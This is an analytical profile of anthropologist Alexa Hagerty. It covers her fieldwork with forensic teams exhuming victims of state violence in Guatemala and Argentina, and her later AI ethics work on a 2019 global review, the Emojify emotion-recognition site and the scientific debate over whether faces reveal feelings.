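# Alexa Hagerty: from the exhumation of mass graves to AI ethics at Cambridge

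## Training in anthropology and fieldwork at mass graves

Alexa Hagerty is an American anthropologist who studies science, technology and human rights. As a doctoral student she joined the forensic teams in Guatemala and Argentina that dig up victims of state violence, identify them and return them to their families. She watched specialists work out what they could infer from the bones. Her first book, *Still Life with Bones* (2023), describes the teams' work. She later took up the ethics of artificial intelligence, including the question of what software can infer from a face, with affiliations at the University of Cambridge.

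### Education and early work

Hagerty received her PhD in anthropology from Stanford University in 2017 with the dissertation *Blood and bone: families, forensic teams, and the poetics of exhuming the dead*. Her method was ethnography, the long, close observation of people in their own setting, usually by taking part in what they do. Her publisher lists the National Science Foundation, the Mellon Foundation and the American Ethnological Society among the bodies that have honoured or funded her research, but doesn't specify what each one funded. She also held a human rights fellowship from the Social Science Research Council in 2013.

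Hagerty's early articles *Réenchanter la mort* (2014), in the French journal *Terrain*, and *Speak Softly to the Dead*, in *Social Anthropology*, are about home funerals, a small North American movement of families who care for a dead relative at home instead of handing the body to a funeral director. Medicine treats a corpse as an inert object, but Hagerty argued that these families act as if the body still had "a fading spark of agency and subjectivity", and that the practice raises the question of what care and communication are possible between the living and the dead. Her work on mass graves starts from the same contrast between treating a body as an object and treating it as a person.

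In her dissertation, Hagerty asks why exhumation after political violence spread so fast from the end of the twentieth century. She accepts but thinks insufficient the usual explanations of DNA testing, a new humanitarian concern for victims, and changing ideas about how a country should deal with the crimes of a fallen regime. She compares her fieldwork with older episodes, including the anatomist Vesalius's revival of dissection in the sixteenth century and Victorian anatomy museums. She concludes that forensic work has always mixed science with spectacle and that technical accounts leave out the symbolic power of a corpse.

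Hagerty had not planned to work in Latin America. She told the Duke Human Rights Center in an interview that her interest in exhumation came first, and that she went to the region after she was surprised to learn that the practice had begun there as recently as 1984.

### The two conflicts and the first forensic teams

Guatemala's troubles go back to 1954, when the United States sponsored the overthrow of its elected president, Jacobo Árbenz. The armed conflict that followed lasted from 1960 to 1996. A UN-sponsored truth commission put the toll at 200,000 dead in a country of eight million, with 626 massacres and 430 villages razed. It held the state responsible for 93 percent of the abuses it documented, found that more than 80 percent of the victims were Maya, and declared that the state had committed genocide. (The publisher's description of Hagerty's book says state forces killed more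 than 200,000 people, which conflates the total death toll with the state's share of the blame.) The commission also estimated that 45,000 people had been "disappeared", a term for people whom a state seizes and usually kills, hiding their bodies and denying knowledge of their fate.

In Argentina, the military dictatorship of 1976 to 1983 disappeared up to 30,000 people. After it fell, judges ordered the excavation of a municipal cemetery in Buenos Aires, and officials used heavy machinery that crushed the bones and mixed them together. Rachel Nolan describes what happened next in her review of Hagerty's book (London Review of Books, 13 July 2023). Activists appealed for outside help, among them the Abuelas and Madres of the Plaza de Mayo, grandmothers and mothers who had marched under the dictatorship to demand the return of their children and grandchildren. Clyde Snow, a Texan forensic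 anthropologist, came in 1984. Many Argentine scientists refused to dig with him, and he could hardly rely on the official experts, who worked for the police and the courts. One coroner had recorded "acute anaemia" as the cause of death for a body full of bullet holes.

Snow's interpreter, a medical student, recruited students of anthropology and archaeology. Guerriero, in *The Trace in the Bones*, quotes Snow's recollection that he warned them the work would be dirty, depressing and dangerous, with no money in it. One of them, Patricia Bernardi, remembered the students worrying that if the military came back, Snow, an American, could go home but they could not. At their first grave they used a teaspoon as a trowel and sifted the soil through a window screen that one of them had taken from his mother's house. They became the Equipo Argentino de Antropología Forense (EAAF), the Argentine Forensic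 Anthropology Team, which has since worked in El Salvador, Kosovo, Iraq, South Africa and elsewhere. Fredy Peccerelli, a Guatemalan who grew up in the Bronx, heard Snow speak and later co-founded its Guatemalan counterpart, the Fundación de Antropología Forense de Guatemala (FAFG).

### How an exhumation works

Forensic exhumation means digging up human remains by scientific methods to identify the dead and document how they died. Hagerty learned the procedure at Xolosinay, an abandoned army garrison in the Guatemalan province of El Quiché. She first described it in *A Lovely Grave for Learning* (2018), an essay for the *Los Angeles Review of Books*, and again in the opening chapter of the book.

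At Xolosinay, the team began its search for graves with a survivor's memory. In the 1980s soldiers there had made a group of prisoners dig a pit and then shot them one at a time. One prisoner dived into the undergrowth and escaped with a bullet in his arm. Thirty years later the tents and paths had gone and the trees had grown, but he remembered standing on the crest of a particular hill. The diggers cut trenches there about eight feet long and six feet deep, and the forensic staff checked the soil for layers that were *revuelto*, or mixed, which means that somebody has dug there before. Insects deep in the ground can be another clue. Most trenches held nothing. When Hagerty arrived, the team had found about twenty bodies and guessed that there were two hundred.

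After four days without a find, senior members let the visiting students work on a grave that the team had already located, covered up again and marked with plastic soda bottles. The students had heard a rumour that the team was keeping these bodies in the ground so that journalists from *The New York Times* would have something to see, and it bothered them because the families were waiting. The more experienced members were unconcerned, because coverage helped with funding and a few weeks was short compared with the years it usually takes to return remains to a family. The mixture of science and spectacle that Hagerty describes in her dissertation came, in this case, from a shortage of funds.

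Near the bodies, the diggers switched from shovels to garden trowels, paintbrushes, chopsticks and fingertips. A team member sifted the loose earth through a colander, feeling for teeth and small hand and foot bones. Excavators record the position of each body and everything around it, partly so that nobody later mistakes damage done in the ground for an injury. This grave held at least five people. A rope still tied one man's wrists behind his back, and a bullet casing lay beside a shattered skull. One body wore boots, which the team considers lucky because they hold the foot bones together until laboratory staff can unwrap them.

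In the laboratory, staff clean the bones, lay out the skeleton, estimate age and sex, and look for injuries. Teeth are a good guide to a child's age because the adult set is visible in the jaw before it comes through. Work can also leave marks on the skeleton, as when a lifetime of kneeling at a loom reshapes the small bones of a weaver's toes. Marks on bone are easy to misread. Hagerty mistook a square cut in one man's spine for the wound that had killed him, and her colleagues laughed and told her that a surgeon had made it while treating a herniated disc.

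Remains can be identified only by comparison. Team members visit relatives, record what they remember and take DNA samples, which the laboratory compares with DNA from a piece of bone or tooth. Clothing can also help; Publishers Weekly's *Still Life with Bones* (2022) mentions neighbours who recognised a body by the pattern of a *huipil*, a handwoven blouse. After the legal formalities, the remains are buried. In one community near Xolosinay, exhumations began in 2006 and the dead were returned in 2015. When Hagerty pressed two team members in a bar, they estimated about a month of work per body, which comes to nearly 4,000 years for all of Guatemala's disappeared. Nolan reports that by 2023 teams had identified 3,781 people in Guatemala and, after forty years, recovered around 1,400 sets of remains in Argentina.

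Hagerty took part as a trainee. She was one of three graduate students in a field school, a short practical course that also brings FAFG some income, and the only one with no forensic background. She shovelled, brushed earth from a skull and a pair of legs under instruction, and cleaned bones with a toothbrush. Later she did similar work in the Argentine team's laboratory in Buenos Aires. The teams made the identifications, so Kirkus Reviews is too generous in crediting her with having "worked diligently to identify" the dead. Hagerty was a social anthropologist studying the teams and the families, and she did the manual work to understand both.

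Hagerty spent the rest of her fieldwork listening to people. At Xolosinay she often dug beside a local man whom she calls Don Jaime, whose brother had vanished after entering the camp. When she asked him for an interview, she expected a private conversation, but about twenty people gathered. He told them how, at twelve, he had found his mother shot dead in their house with his baby brother on her back. Six more people spoke after him. This was *testimonio*, a Latin American practice of bearing witness in public to violence and oppression. Hagerty told the Duke Human Rights Center that it can provide some of the accountability that courts withhold, because speakers name the guilty in front of their neighbours.

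Hagerty was not sure her presence did any good. Simic's review, *Reading the Bones of the Dead* (2023), opens with a meeting at which a local woman invited a room of survivors to give their testimony to "the North American anthropologist". In the text of the review that Pam (2023) reposted, Hagerty feels like an intruder and knows that telling such stories can retraumatise people without lifting them out of poverty or bringing them peace.

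### The argument of the book

The American Scholar's *Listening to the Dead* quotes Hagerty as placing forensic exhumation "at the crossroads of two ways of thinking about the body". A skeleton is both an object that may contain evidence of a crime and a person whom somebody loved. She recalls experiencing the shift between the two during a lesson on teeth. She was fitting a child's loose teeth back into the jaw when, for a moment, she saw a girl of five or six with big brown eyes. Then the teeth were like dice again. At first she had been afraid of crying in front of the team, but by then she was afraid of feeling nothing.

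Hagerty argues in the book that good work needs both attitudes. An anthropologist who runs away weeping will do the job badly, she writes, and so will one who shovels bones as if they were sticks. She goes on to argue that the science also works as a ritual, in that finding, naming and burying the dead can repair families and even societies. She does not promise that it will, and writes that exhumation "can divide brothers and restore fathers".

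The two attitudes conflict in a case from the Buenos Aires laboratory. *In Argentina, How the Bones of the Dead Communicate With the Living*, an extract from the book, begins with Adolfo Scilingo, a retired navy officer who in 1994 approached a journalist and confessed to taking part in "death flights". A navy doctor sedated the prisoners, soldiers dragged them onto a plane, and Scilingo pushed them, still alive, into the sea. He admitted to killing thirty people. Hagerty and two colleagues, Emilia and Adriana, then examine the skeleton of a man who died this way. The skeleton is whole but fractured throughout, and Hagerty finds herself backed against the wall with her hands around her neck. The team has already matched him through its DNA database, and his family will bury him once a judge signs the papers.

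Emilia says "Que lástima" ("what a pity") about returning a man's body for burial, then immediately corrects herself, because returning bodies is the purpose of the work. Hagerty thinks the slip was honest. After the burial, nobody will be able to touch his fractures again, and what happened to him will survive only in words. Hagerty calls this regret "forensic melancholy," but still believes his body should be returned.

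This is an excellent illustration of the conflict, since the mourners gain what the examiners lose. Hagerty's suggestion that an examiner can decipher a story from bones alone is less convincing. By her own account, injuries from a death flight share features with those from falls off buildings and bridges. People needed the history of the flights and a DNA match, as well as the skeleton, to know who this man was and that he was thrown from an aircraft. Nolan begins her review with the same caution, that bones cannot show who committed the violence.

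### The Mothers who refused

Some of the victims' closest relatives opposed exhumation. Nolan writes that at one site in 1985, fifteen women from the Abuelas shouted and threw stones at the Argentine team. This shook the young scientists, who saw the women as heroes. The Madres split a year later, partly over exhumation. Hebe de Bonafini, one of the opponents, said that others wanted the wound to dry, but "We want it to continue bleeding." She argued that exhumation would turn a mass atrocity into private grief. As long as the disappeared remained missing, their families shared a single public accusation against the state. If the state returned bones one family at a time, each family would hold its own funeral, and the shared accusation would break up into thousands of separate bereavements.

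One reply is that exhumation made at least one killing more public. At the 1985 trial of the former dictator Jorge Rafael Videla and eight other officers, Snow projected a picture of the skull of Liliana Carmen Pereyra, a young woman who, according to the military, had died fighting as a guerrilla. His team had glued the skull together from twenty pieces, and it had a three-inch hole of the kind a close-range shot leaves. The trial ended in convictions, but laws passed in 1986 and 1987 shielded the military from prosecution, and in 1990 President Carlos Menem pardoned Videla and the other junta leaders. De Bonafini was right that Argentina might choose to forget. The exhumations could not prevent this, but nothing in these events suggests that they caused it. By Hagerty's account, Scilingo's confession forced the country to face the subject again.

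Other relatives wanted the bodies. Berta Schubaroff, one of the Abuelas, described kissing and caressing the bones of her son Marcelo when she received them. In *Among bodies*, a study of one Argentine identification, Panizo found that giving a disappeared person a body again can change the structure of the family, which fits Hagerty's line about brothers and fathers.

Hagerty respects the refusal, and she points out that forensic circles do not always admit how many families share it. Some have religious reasons. Others, in Guatemala, have good reason to be afraid, because killers who never went to prison live next door to their victims' relatives. When the town of Rabinal gathered in 2003 to rebury seventy people from a mass grave, Efraín Ríos Montt, the general who had ruled during the worst of the massacres, arrived in the main square with his supporters. Hagerty told the Duke Human Rights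 Center, however, that most of the people she spoke with wanted exhumation, so what she knows about its power to repair comes largely from those who had chosen it.

Later scholarship has questioned the idea of repair. *Mourning violent deaths and disappearances* (2023) argues, with examples from Argentina, that humanitarian forensic work understands mourning too narrowly, as a process that ends in closure, when the attachment between the living and the dead often continues after the funeral. If so, the teams' supporters promise too much, but de Bonafini's fear is also somewhat less justified, since a mother can bury her child and continue to accuse. *A political dimension of grief* (2020), which draws on long fieldwork in Guatemala, notes that relatives' mourning has served as a tool of peace-building, which ties individual healing to the healing of a society. Healing in a society is much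 harder to show. A Guatemalan court convicted Ríos Montt of genocide in 2013, the first such conviction of a former head of state in his own country, but the verdict was annulled ten days later.

### Reception

Reviewers mostly admired the book. Kirkus Reviews called it "soulful but unsentimental" and compared it to *The Bone Woman*, Clea Koff's account of similar work in Rwanda and Bosnia. The main complaint was about style. In a passage reproduced by Book Marks, the *New York Times Book Review* critic liked the short, broken-up scenes but thought some ended with more drama and metaphor than they needed. The *Times Literary Supplement* disagreed and praised Hagerty for avoiding clumsy metaphors. The extract about the death-flight victim, which moves from his skeleton to Odysseus and the lost music of Homer, somewhat supports the complaint.

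In 2024 the book won Duke University's Juan E. Méndez Book Award, which goes to a current work of non-fiction in English on human rights, democracy and social justice in contemporary Latin America. Duke Today's *Latin American Families Fighting for Justice and the Forensic Scientists Who Helped* (2024) quotes Deborah Jakubs, the university's librarian emerita, calling the book "part indictment, part lamentation and part memoir". One of the judges, María McFarland Sánchez-Moreno, praised Hagerty's careful treatment of her subjects, which she thought kept readers from turning away. Hagerty said she shared the honour with the families and the forensic teams.

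In October 2025 she wrote about the book again in *Message from the Author*, a short piece for her publisher's higher education site. She wrote that exhumation provides evidence for prosecutions, lets families bury their dead with dignity, and gives societies a factual record to set against denial. She connected this with the wars in Gaza, Ukraine and Sudan, and asked who would stay to do the slow work of recovery once international attention had moved on. The piece does not mention the women who threw stones in 1985 or the brothers whom an exhumation can divide.

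## Dovetail Labs and the turn to AI ethics

Hagerty published her essay on the graves at Xolosinay in June 2018. Six months later she was working on a Microsoft-funded review of the effects of artificial intelligence on societies around the world. She did this work through Dovetail Labs, a company she had founded with Igor Rubinov, a researcher also affiliated with Princeton University.

Zonebourse's *Postes actifs de Igor Rubinov*, an entry on a French investor site, places the company in San Francisco. The company brought insights from social science to the development of ethical technology, and its services included "perspective bridging" and "constellation thinking". TechRadar's *Alexa Hagerty*, a short biography, describes Hagerty, the company's co-founder, as interested in how ethical ideals take shape in the real world. Neither page gives a founding date, but the company existed by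 2019, when its name appeared on the review. Zonebourse lists Rubinov's posts there as current, but Hagerty's own biographies from 2021 onwards omit the company, and it is unclear whether it still operates.

Hagerty was also teaching in Paris at the time, on a master's programme in interdisciplinary social science at the École des hautes études en sciences sociales (EHESS).

### The 2019 review

In *Global AI Ethics* (2019), Hagerty and Rubinov asked how AI affects people outside the United States and Western Europe. Over nine weeks, from December 2018 to February 2019, sixteen scholars reviewed more than 800 journal articles and books in over a dozen languages, as well as policy papers, government reports and local news. They covered Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Middle East, and Southern and Eastern Europe, focusing on fourteen countries. They wrote reports of 30 to 60 pages on single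 countries or regions, and a core team combined them.

Hagerty and Rubinov call AI a "technosocial system", meaning that its technical side is inseparable from the society that makes and uses it. People's hopes and fears influence which technologies they build. Designers then decide what counts as data and whom to collect it from. According to a World Economic Forum paper that Hagerty and Rubinov cite, an average American household can generate a data point every six seconds, while the average household in Mozambique, where about 90 percent of people have no internet access, generates none. Developers who rely on such data are likely to overlook what Mozambicans need.

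A system that works as its designers intended can still do harm in an unjust setting. Saudi women could not travel abroad without a male guardian's consent, and the government replaced the paper permit with an app that sent the guardian a text message about a woman's movements. The software enforced an existing rule and was neither faulty nor biased. Some women fought back with other technology. The activist Manal al-Sharif, for example, told her Twitter followers whenever her husband received one of these messages.

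In the review, Hagerty and Rubinov also reject what the anthropologist and physician Arthur Kleinman calls the "trait list approach" to culture, in which the Chinese believe one thing and Americans another. In their best example, from a clinic in California, a Mexican immigrant with HIV kept missing appointments for his four-year-old son, who also had the virus. The doctor asked a medical anthropologist which cultural beliefs were keeping them away. The anthropologist found that the father was a low-paid bus driver who could not afford to miss work. A technology company could easily make the same mistake by blaming local beliefs for a product's failure when the cause was slow broadband.

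People can also blame culture to avoid responsibility. During a cholera epidemic in an Indigenous community in Venezuela, officials attributed the deaths to the victims' way of life, although cholera is highly treatable and the health ministry had failed to respond adequately. Hagerty and Rubinov instead define culture as a changing stock of shared understandings that is inseparable from history, politics and economics. People can share these understandings without agreeing about them.

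They do not always keep to this. They suggest that Americans fear killer robots because of the *Terminator* films, while the Japanese, who grew up with Astro Boy, may be more relaxed about living with robots. They immediately correct this by pointing out that most Japanese families do not want a robot to look after an elderly relative. But they also write that someone who grew up in China is more likely to think of privacy as belonging to the family than to the individual, which is very close to an item on a trait list.

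### What words mean in different places

In 2018 sixteen governments published national AI strategies, all of which included some ethical principles. Hagerty and Rubinov argue that the words in such principles change meaning from one country to another. They illustrate this well with "privacy". Dutch families eat dinner in front of uncurtained windows, which would make many Americans uncomfortable. Americans discussing the European Union's main law on personal data talk about "privacy", whereas Europeans talk about "data protection", a term that reflects different concerns about individuals, governments and companies.

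The review makes the same claim about "fairness" but gives no example of the word meaning something different in another country. The works it cites for the claim are all about privacy. The claim is plausible, since people disagree about fairness even within a single country, but the review doesn't establish it.

Their most detailed case is from Brazil, where Facebook translated its "like" button as *curtir*, which is closer to "enjoy". The anthropologists Rodrigo Ochigame and James Holston followed an Indigenous collective in the state of Mato Grosso do Sul that was trying to regain its land from powerful agribusinesses. The group reached the public mainly through Facebook, where it posted videos of attacks by private militias and photographs of the funerals of murdered activists. Many users thought the posts important but were reluctant to click "enjoy" on a photograph of a funeral. Facebook's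 filtering algorithm treated the lack of clicks as a sign that the posts were unpopular and showed them to fewer people.

This is a good example of a technical choice with political consequences that nobody planned. The deeper problem was that Facebook used a single cheerful button to measure whether a post mattered. English speakers also hesitate to "like" a photograph of a funeral, and Facebook added buttons for sadness and anger in 2016. The translation *curtir* probably made the harm worse, but it is hard to say by how much because Hagerty and Rubinov don't compare these users with users in other languages.

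### Inequality and instability

In the review, Hagerty and Rubinov mainly argue that AI tends to widen existing inequality. Their evidence is mostly American and includes a recruiting tool biased against women, lending algorithms that discriminated against Latino and African American borrowers, and facial recognition that was least accurate for African Americans. They argue that the pattern is global and that poorer countries may suffer more from it. More than a third of humanity lives under authoritarian rule and nearly half lives on less than $5.50 a day, so any further inequality could do severe damage.

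Poorer countries also stood to gain less. The consultancy PwC had forecast that AI would generate $15.7 trillion by 2030, with 70 percent going to China and the United States. People elsewhere were already doing some of the industry's worst-paid work, tracing and labelling photographs used to train AI systems.

India's biometric identity programme, Aadhaar, is one of the few cases in the review with evidence of large-scale harm. Some patients dropped out of HIV treatment because they feared that the system would expose them, and the Indian news site *The Wire* linked 25 of 42 hunger-related deaths since 2017 to problems with Aadhaar. By 2018 the programme had registered 92 percent of a population of 1.339 billion. Hagerty and Rubinov note that in a system of this size even a 2 percent error rate could affect millions of people; for Aadhaar it would be about 25 million. Supporters of the programme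 argue that poor people need formal identification to use public services.

They then turn to instability, noting that scholars in several disciplines have linked inequality to civil unrest, authoritarian government and violent conflict, and that the effects can cross borders through migration and financial markets. They reason that if AI widens inequality, it endangers whole societies, including people who never suffer from a biased system. They also quote the political scientist Virginia Eubanks, who warns that "systems tested in low rights environments will eventually be used on everyone."

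The argument gives comfortable people a selfish reason to care, but it is the weakest part of the review. Hagerty and Rubinov write that "any" increase in inequality carries risks for entire societies. But many very unequal countries have been stable for decades, so the size of the increase matters, and the review does not estimate it. It also cites general works on inequality, such as Thomas Piketty's history of capital, which cannot show what AI adds to inequality.

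### How much the evidence supports

The sixteen scholars found almost no systematic research on the social effects of AI anywhere in the world. Hagerty and Rubinov therefore treated what they call "proxy technologies", including mobile phones, social media and CCTV, as early signs of what AI would do.

The Saudi app and the Brazilian button are enough to support Hagerty and Rubinov's claim that the effects of a technology depend on where people use it, and there is no reason to expect AI to be an exception. The review also makes a convincing case for researchers who know the region and its languages. Foreign journalists had reported that China was using facial recognition and AI to give every citizen a single "social credit" score. Hagerty and Rubinov explain that the programme was a patchwork of local experiments and efforts to enforce existing laws, with no single national score and no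 data from facial recognition.

The proxies are much less useful for showing that AI widens inequality in poorer countries. People buy phones for their own purposes, and a phone can help a poor farmer as well as a rich one. But someone whose loan or benefit depends on an algorithm has not chosen it and may not know about it. CCTV is a closer proxy, but only for surveillance. The AI projects Hagerty and Rubinov list could widen inequality or narrow it. A hospital in Delhi was screening chest X-rays for tuberculosis with what they call remarkable success, and Nigerian farmers were using machine learning to choose crops, while the Delhi police were using an algorithm to find crime "hotspots".

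Hagerty and Rubinov are inconsistent about how much they know. They write in their abstract that the literature indicates a global pattern of AI exacerbating inequality, but later, on facial recognition and policing in Brazil, they admit that without research on the ground "we can only speculate". The second statement describes the evidence more accurately. They also do not list their search terms or their rules for including a work, so another team could not repeat the review.

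The review predates the chatbots that hundreds of millions of people now use. Hagerty and Rubinov mostly imagined governments or companies installing AI in their own countries. Anyone with a phone and a connection can use a chatbot, so the spread of mobile phones is a better proxy than it was in 2019, and it is harder to predict who will gain.

The funding is another reason for some caution. Hagerty and Rubinov disclose that Microsoft paid for the research, and they quote or cite with approval three people who worked there: Kate Crawford, danah boyd and Julie Brill. The products they criticise come from other companies, chiefly Facebook. There is no sign that Microsoft influenced the findings. Still, Hagerty and Rubinov's main recommendation was that the industry needed more ethnographic research, and Dovetail Labs' business was supplying social science to the industry.

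### From observing communities to giving them power

Two years later, Hagerty wrote opening remarks for *The State of AI Ethics Report Volume 4* (Gupta, Ganapini and colleagues, 2021), soon after Google had forced out Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, two AI ethics researchers. A leading conference in the field had suspended Google's sponsorship, and another researcher, Luke Stark, had refused an award from the company. Hagerty wrote that the field now had to examine itself, including its research funding and the pressure on researchers and journalists. She did not mention that Microsoft had funded her own review.

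Her remedy had also changed. In 2019 she and Rubinov wanted researchers to observe how AI affects communities. By 2021 she wanted those communities to take part in the research and help decide which systems to build, what to ban, and when a solution without technology would be better. She was trying this in Emojify, a website where the public could test emotion recognition.

She acknowledged that participation can be a sham. Mona Sloane and colleagues had warned of "participation washing", in which organisations consult people for show or exploit their contributions. Hagerty also quoted Sherry Arnstein, who in 1969 distinguished an "empty ritual of participation" from real power over the outcome. Whether participants have that power is the right test, but it is hard to meet when a company or government keeps the final decision.

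### The link between mass graves and data

Neither the 2019 review nor the 2021 remarks explain why an anthropologist of exhumation took up AI. The closest thing to a link is a footnote in the review, where Hagerty and Rubinov cite Hagerty's Xolosinay essay as a discussion of "traveling technologies". They were arguing that a technology changes when people move it to a new place, as forensic exhumation did when it moved from Argentina to Guatemala. The footnote does not address how states use information about their citizens.

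Hagerty connected the two subjects in public in 2023, more than four years after she had begun the review. That December she wrote on Bluesky that a *New York Times* article about her book, published on 14 March, had captured how the fieldwork "informs my research on AI". The same day she announced that her TEDx talk, "Dangerous Data: How your phone threatens your human rights", was online. She promised a "surprising link between your phone and genocidal violence" and added that she talked softly but was "angry as hell". This connection may already have been her motive in 2018, but nothing she published at the time confirms it.

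TEDxJacksonville's page for the talk, *Alexa Hagerty, PhD*, summarises her argument. Hagerty has exhumed the victims of governments that disappeared their own citizens, so she knows how a state can turn an archive of data into a weapon. AI makes such archives more dangerous because it is powerful and developing quickly. Some of the harms are obvious, such as spyware on a journalist's phone or facial recognition used to track Uyghur communities. Others are harder to document, as when police forecast crime from unreliable records, or when people stay away from a protest because they expect to be watched. She concludes that societies urgently need practical ways to make AI systems respect democracy and human rights.

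Guatemala's history supports the first step. A military intelligence logbook that became public in 1999 lists 183 people the security forces seized between 1983 and 1985, many with a photograph, and uses a code for those they killed. But files on individuals mattered less in the countryside, where the army destroyed whole Maya villages and did not need to know much about the people it shot. The argument about data therefore fits the disappearances better than the massacres, which were the larger part of the genocide.

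But records also help to find the dead and convict the guilty. The same Guatemalan logbook later helped forensic scientists identify remains from a former army base. Science for the People's *Redeeming Genetics* describes Argentina's National Genetic Data Bank as essential to identifying people, now including adults who are trying to recover their true identities. President Javier Milei's government has moved to cut the bank's funding, which threatens human rights by weakening an archive.

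AI can help in the same way. *Anthropology and the AI turn in global governance* reports the hope that it will let international organisations document abuses in places that investigators cannot easily reach. The *data science* page of Citizen Evidence Lab, an Amnesty International project, lists work on using AI to extend research on Darfur and on predicting where to look for clandestine graves in Mexico. Hagerty asks her audience to sign Amnesty's petition against facial recognition for mass surveillance.

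In *Are new technologies a human rights threat or a resource for action?*, the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's April 2023 announcement of an online discussion, Hagerty called the implications of new technology for human rights "profound and contradictory". As an example of the benefits, she cited the use of satellite data to locate suspected mass graves. She warned that aid agencies can end up experimenting on vulnerable people, and that companies can use human rights assessments to claim diligence without being accountable to anyone.

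The objection narrows her argument but doesn't defeat it. A mother who gives a forensic team her DNA has chosen to do so and knows how the team will use it, while the people in the military logbook had no such choice. The important questions are who controls a record and whether the people in it can refuse, and the answers can change with the next government. A database of relatives' DNA would also help a regime that wanted to find those relatives.

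In the 2019 review, Hagerty worried that people in countries like Mozambique would lose out because they generated so little data. In the talk, she worries instead that states and companies hold too much. Both can be true, but collecting more data on Mozambican households to include them would also give a future government more to use against them.

Her practical advice deals with only part of this. She recommends the private messaging app Signal, a consumer guide to intrusive devices, and reporting harmful AI to the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group. These steps may protect someone from a company or help expose a bad system, but they don't give people a way to leave a national identity register.

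## Cambridge research on emotion recognition and pregnancy prediction

Hagerty's Emojify website dealt with emotion recognition, software that is supposed to infer what people feel from their faces or other bodily signals. Facial recognition, by contrast, identifies a person by matching a face to stored images. She then studied a government system in Argentina that officials said could predict which girls would become pregnant. Both projects concern software that classifies people by something it cannot observe.

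### Two research centres

When Emojify appeared, Biometric Update's *Researchers create online game to spread emotion recognition awareness* listed Hagerty at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, while Tech Monitor called her a research associate at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Neither outlet gives dates for these posts, which may have overlapped. Emojify is the only project of hers they link to either centre. By August 2023 she was publishing from a third Cambridge centre, the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy.

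OpenMind's profile of a CSER director, *Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh*, describes the Leverhulme Centre as a collaboration with Oxford, Imperial College and Berkeley on the opportunities and challenges of AI. In *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, a submission to the UK Parliament, Avin, Sundaram and colleagues write that CSER studies risks "that could lead to human extinction or civilisational collapse". Both centres now belong to Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity.

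Hagerty does not seem to have publicly discussed AI causing extinction or a global catastrophe. The summary of her talk on TEDxJacksonville's page comes closest, citing a warning from the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights that some current uses of AI are incompatible with human rights. All her examples there involve harm from systems already in use.

### Emojify

Emojify went online in April 2021. Visitors turned on a webcam and pulled faces, and the software labelled each one as happiness, sadness, fear, surprise, disgust or anger. It did not store the images. In the Fake Smile game, players made these expressions on demand, and Engadget's *This browser game shows the limits of AI emotion recognition software* notes that a false smile easily passed for happiness. Hagerty told Tech Monitor that people also smile out of embarrassment or disbelief.

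The software could also get the expression wrong. When Yokoi (2021) made what she thought was a happy face, it labelled her fearful. Engineers may be able to fix that mistake by training the software on more faces. The false smile is a harder problem because the software identified the expression correctly, but the expression was misleading.

In the other game, Wink/Blink, players used a photograph and a short text about the situation to decide whether the person pictured was winking or blinking. The example is famous in Hagerty's discipline. Clifford Geertz borrowed it from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle in 1973 to explain why an ethnographer must record what a movement means as well as the movement. The game is an uneven comparison between people and software because only the players had the text. A person without it would also be guessing, and newer AI models can read a text and an image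 together.

Dovetail Labs built the site. The team consisted of Hagerty, Rubinov, Joe McCraw and Alexandra Albert, a citizen science researcher at University College London. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, funded the project together with the Wellcome Trust, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and Omidyar Network. They supported fifteen experiments with grants of up to £31,250 each.

Nesta's *Experiments in collective intelligence design 2.0* reports 15,207 unique visits during the four-week experiment and more than 40,000 in all. It does not give the number of people who played the games or answered the questions. Most people who gave feedback "remained sceptical" of the technology, mainly because they thought it was inaccurate and too crude for human emotions.

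Emojify succeeded as publicity but settled very little as an experiment. Under Nesta's more ambitious outline of the grant, Dovetail Labs was to set up citizen science labs and test whether taking part changed people's minds. The published results include no measurement from before the games, so they can't show whether visitors changed their minds. Hagerty and her colleagues had also designed the site to expose the technology's flaws, so a sceptical audience was to be expected. They planned an academic paper based on the answers, but it does not seem to have come out.

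### Whether faces show feelings

In *AI Is Increasingly Being Used to Identify Emotions, Here's What's at Stake*, published in The Conversation, Hagerty and Albert argued that faces do not reliably show feelings, that emotion recognition systems are racially biased, and that people might not want even an accurate system.

Most emotion recognition relies on the theory that a few basic emotions are innate and that people everywhere express them in the same way. The psychologist Paul Ekman developed this theory in the 1960s. Crawford (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Misreading Human Emotion*, describes how Ekman took flash cards to the highlands of Papua New Guinea in 1967 because he had heard that the Fore people there had little contact with the outside world. If they matched faces to emotions as Americans did, they could hardly have learned to do so from American films.

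In 2019 the Association for Psychological Science published a review of the evidence by Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues, who began with different views on the nature of emotion. They concluded that nobody can readily infer a person's emotional state from facial movements alone. For instance, angry people scowl less than a third of the time, and people also scowl when they are concentrating. Software that equates a scowl with anger will therefore miss most angry people and mislabel some who are not angry.

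Defenders of the theory can reasonably reply that a faked smile on a webcam doesn't refute Ekman, because he never claimed that faces always show what people feel. He held that people learn "display rules" about when to hide or exaggerate a feeling. Newer evidence also supports him. In 2021, Alan Cowen and colleagues reported in *Nature* that they had used machine learning to analyze six million videos from 144 countries and found that sixteen facial expressions tended to occur in similar situations around the world.

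That study makes it hard to argue that expressions are arbitrary or purely cultural. But Cowen's team measured the situations where expressions occur, and did not ask the people in the videos what they felt. A tendency across millions of videos may be enough for a company comparing two advertisements, but it is a poor basis for a border guard's decision about one traveller. The uses that worried Hagerty most, in policing, hiring and border control, are decisions about individuals.

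In a study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, researchers gave general-purpose AI models a standard set of photographs of actors posing emotions, and the best models labelled roughly 85 percent correctly. An answer counted as correct if it matched the expression the actor was told to make. A high score therefore shows that software can recognise a posed face, which Ekman's critics never denied, but not what an unposed face reveals. Developers nonetheless make broader claims. Cambridge Consultants' *Unlocking Human-Machine Understanding with emotion monitoring* (2021) announced work on the "first systems capable of actually understanding people".

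### Bias, surveillance and the law

Hagerty and Albert's second objection was bias. They cited Lauren Rhue's 2018 study of photographs of professional basketball players, which found that emotion recognition systems rated Black players' faces as angrier than white players' faces, whatever their expression. Hagerty and Albert acknowledged that there was little research on racial bias in emotion recognition and drew support from the larger literature on facial recognition. The inference is plausible, but the two kinds of software do different jobs, and a system can identify Black and white individuals equally well and still rate one group as angry more often.

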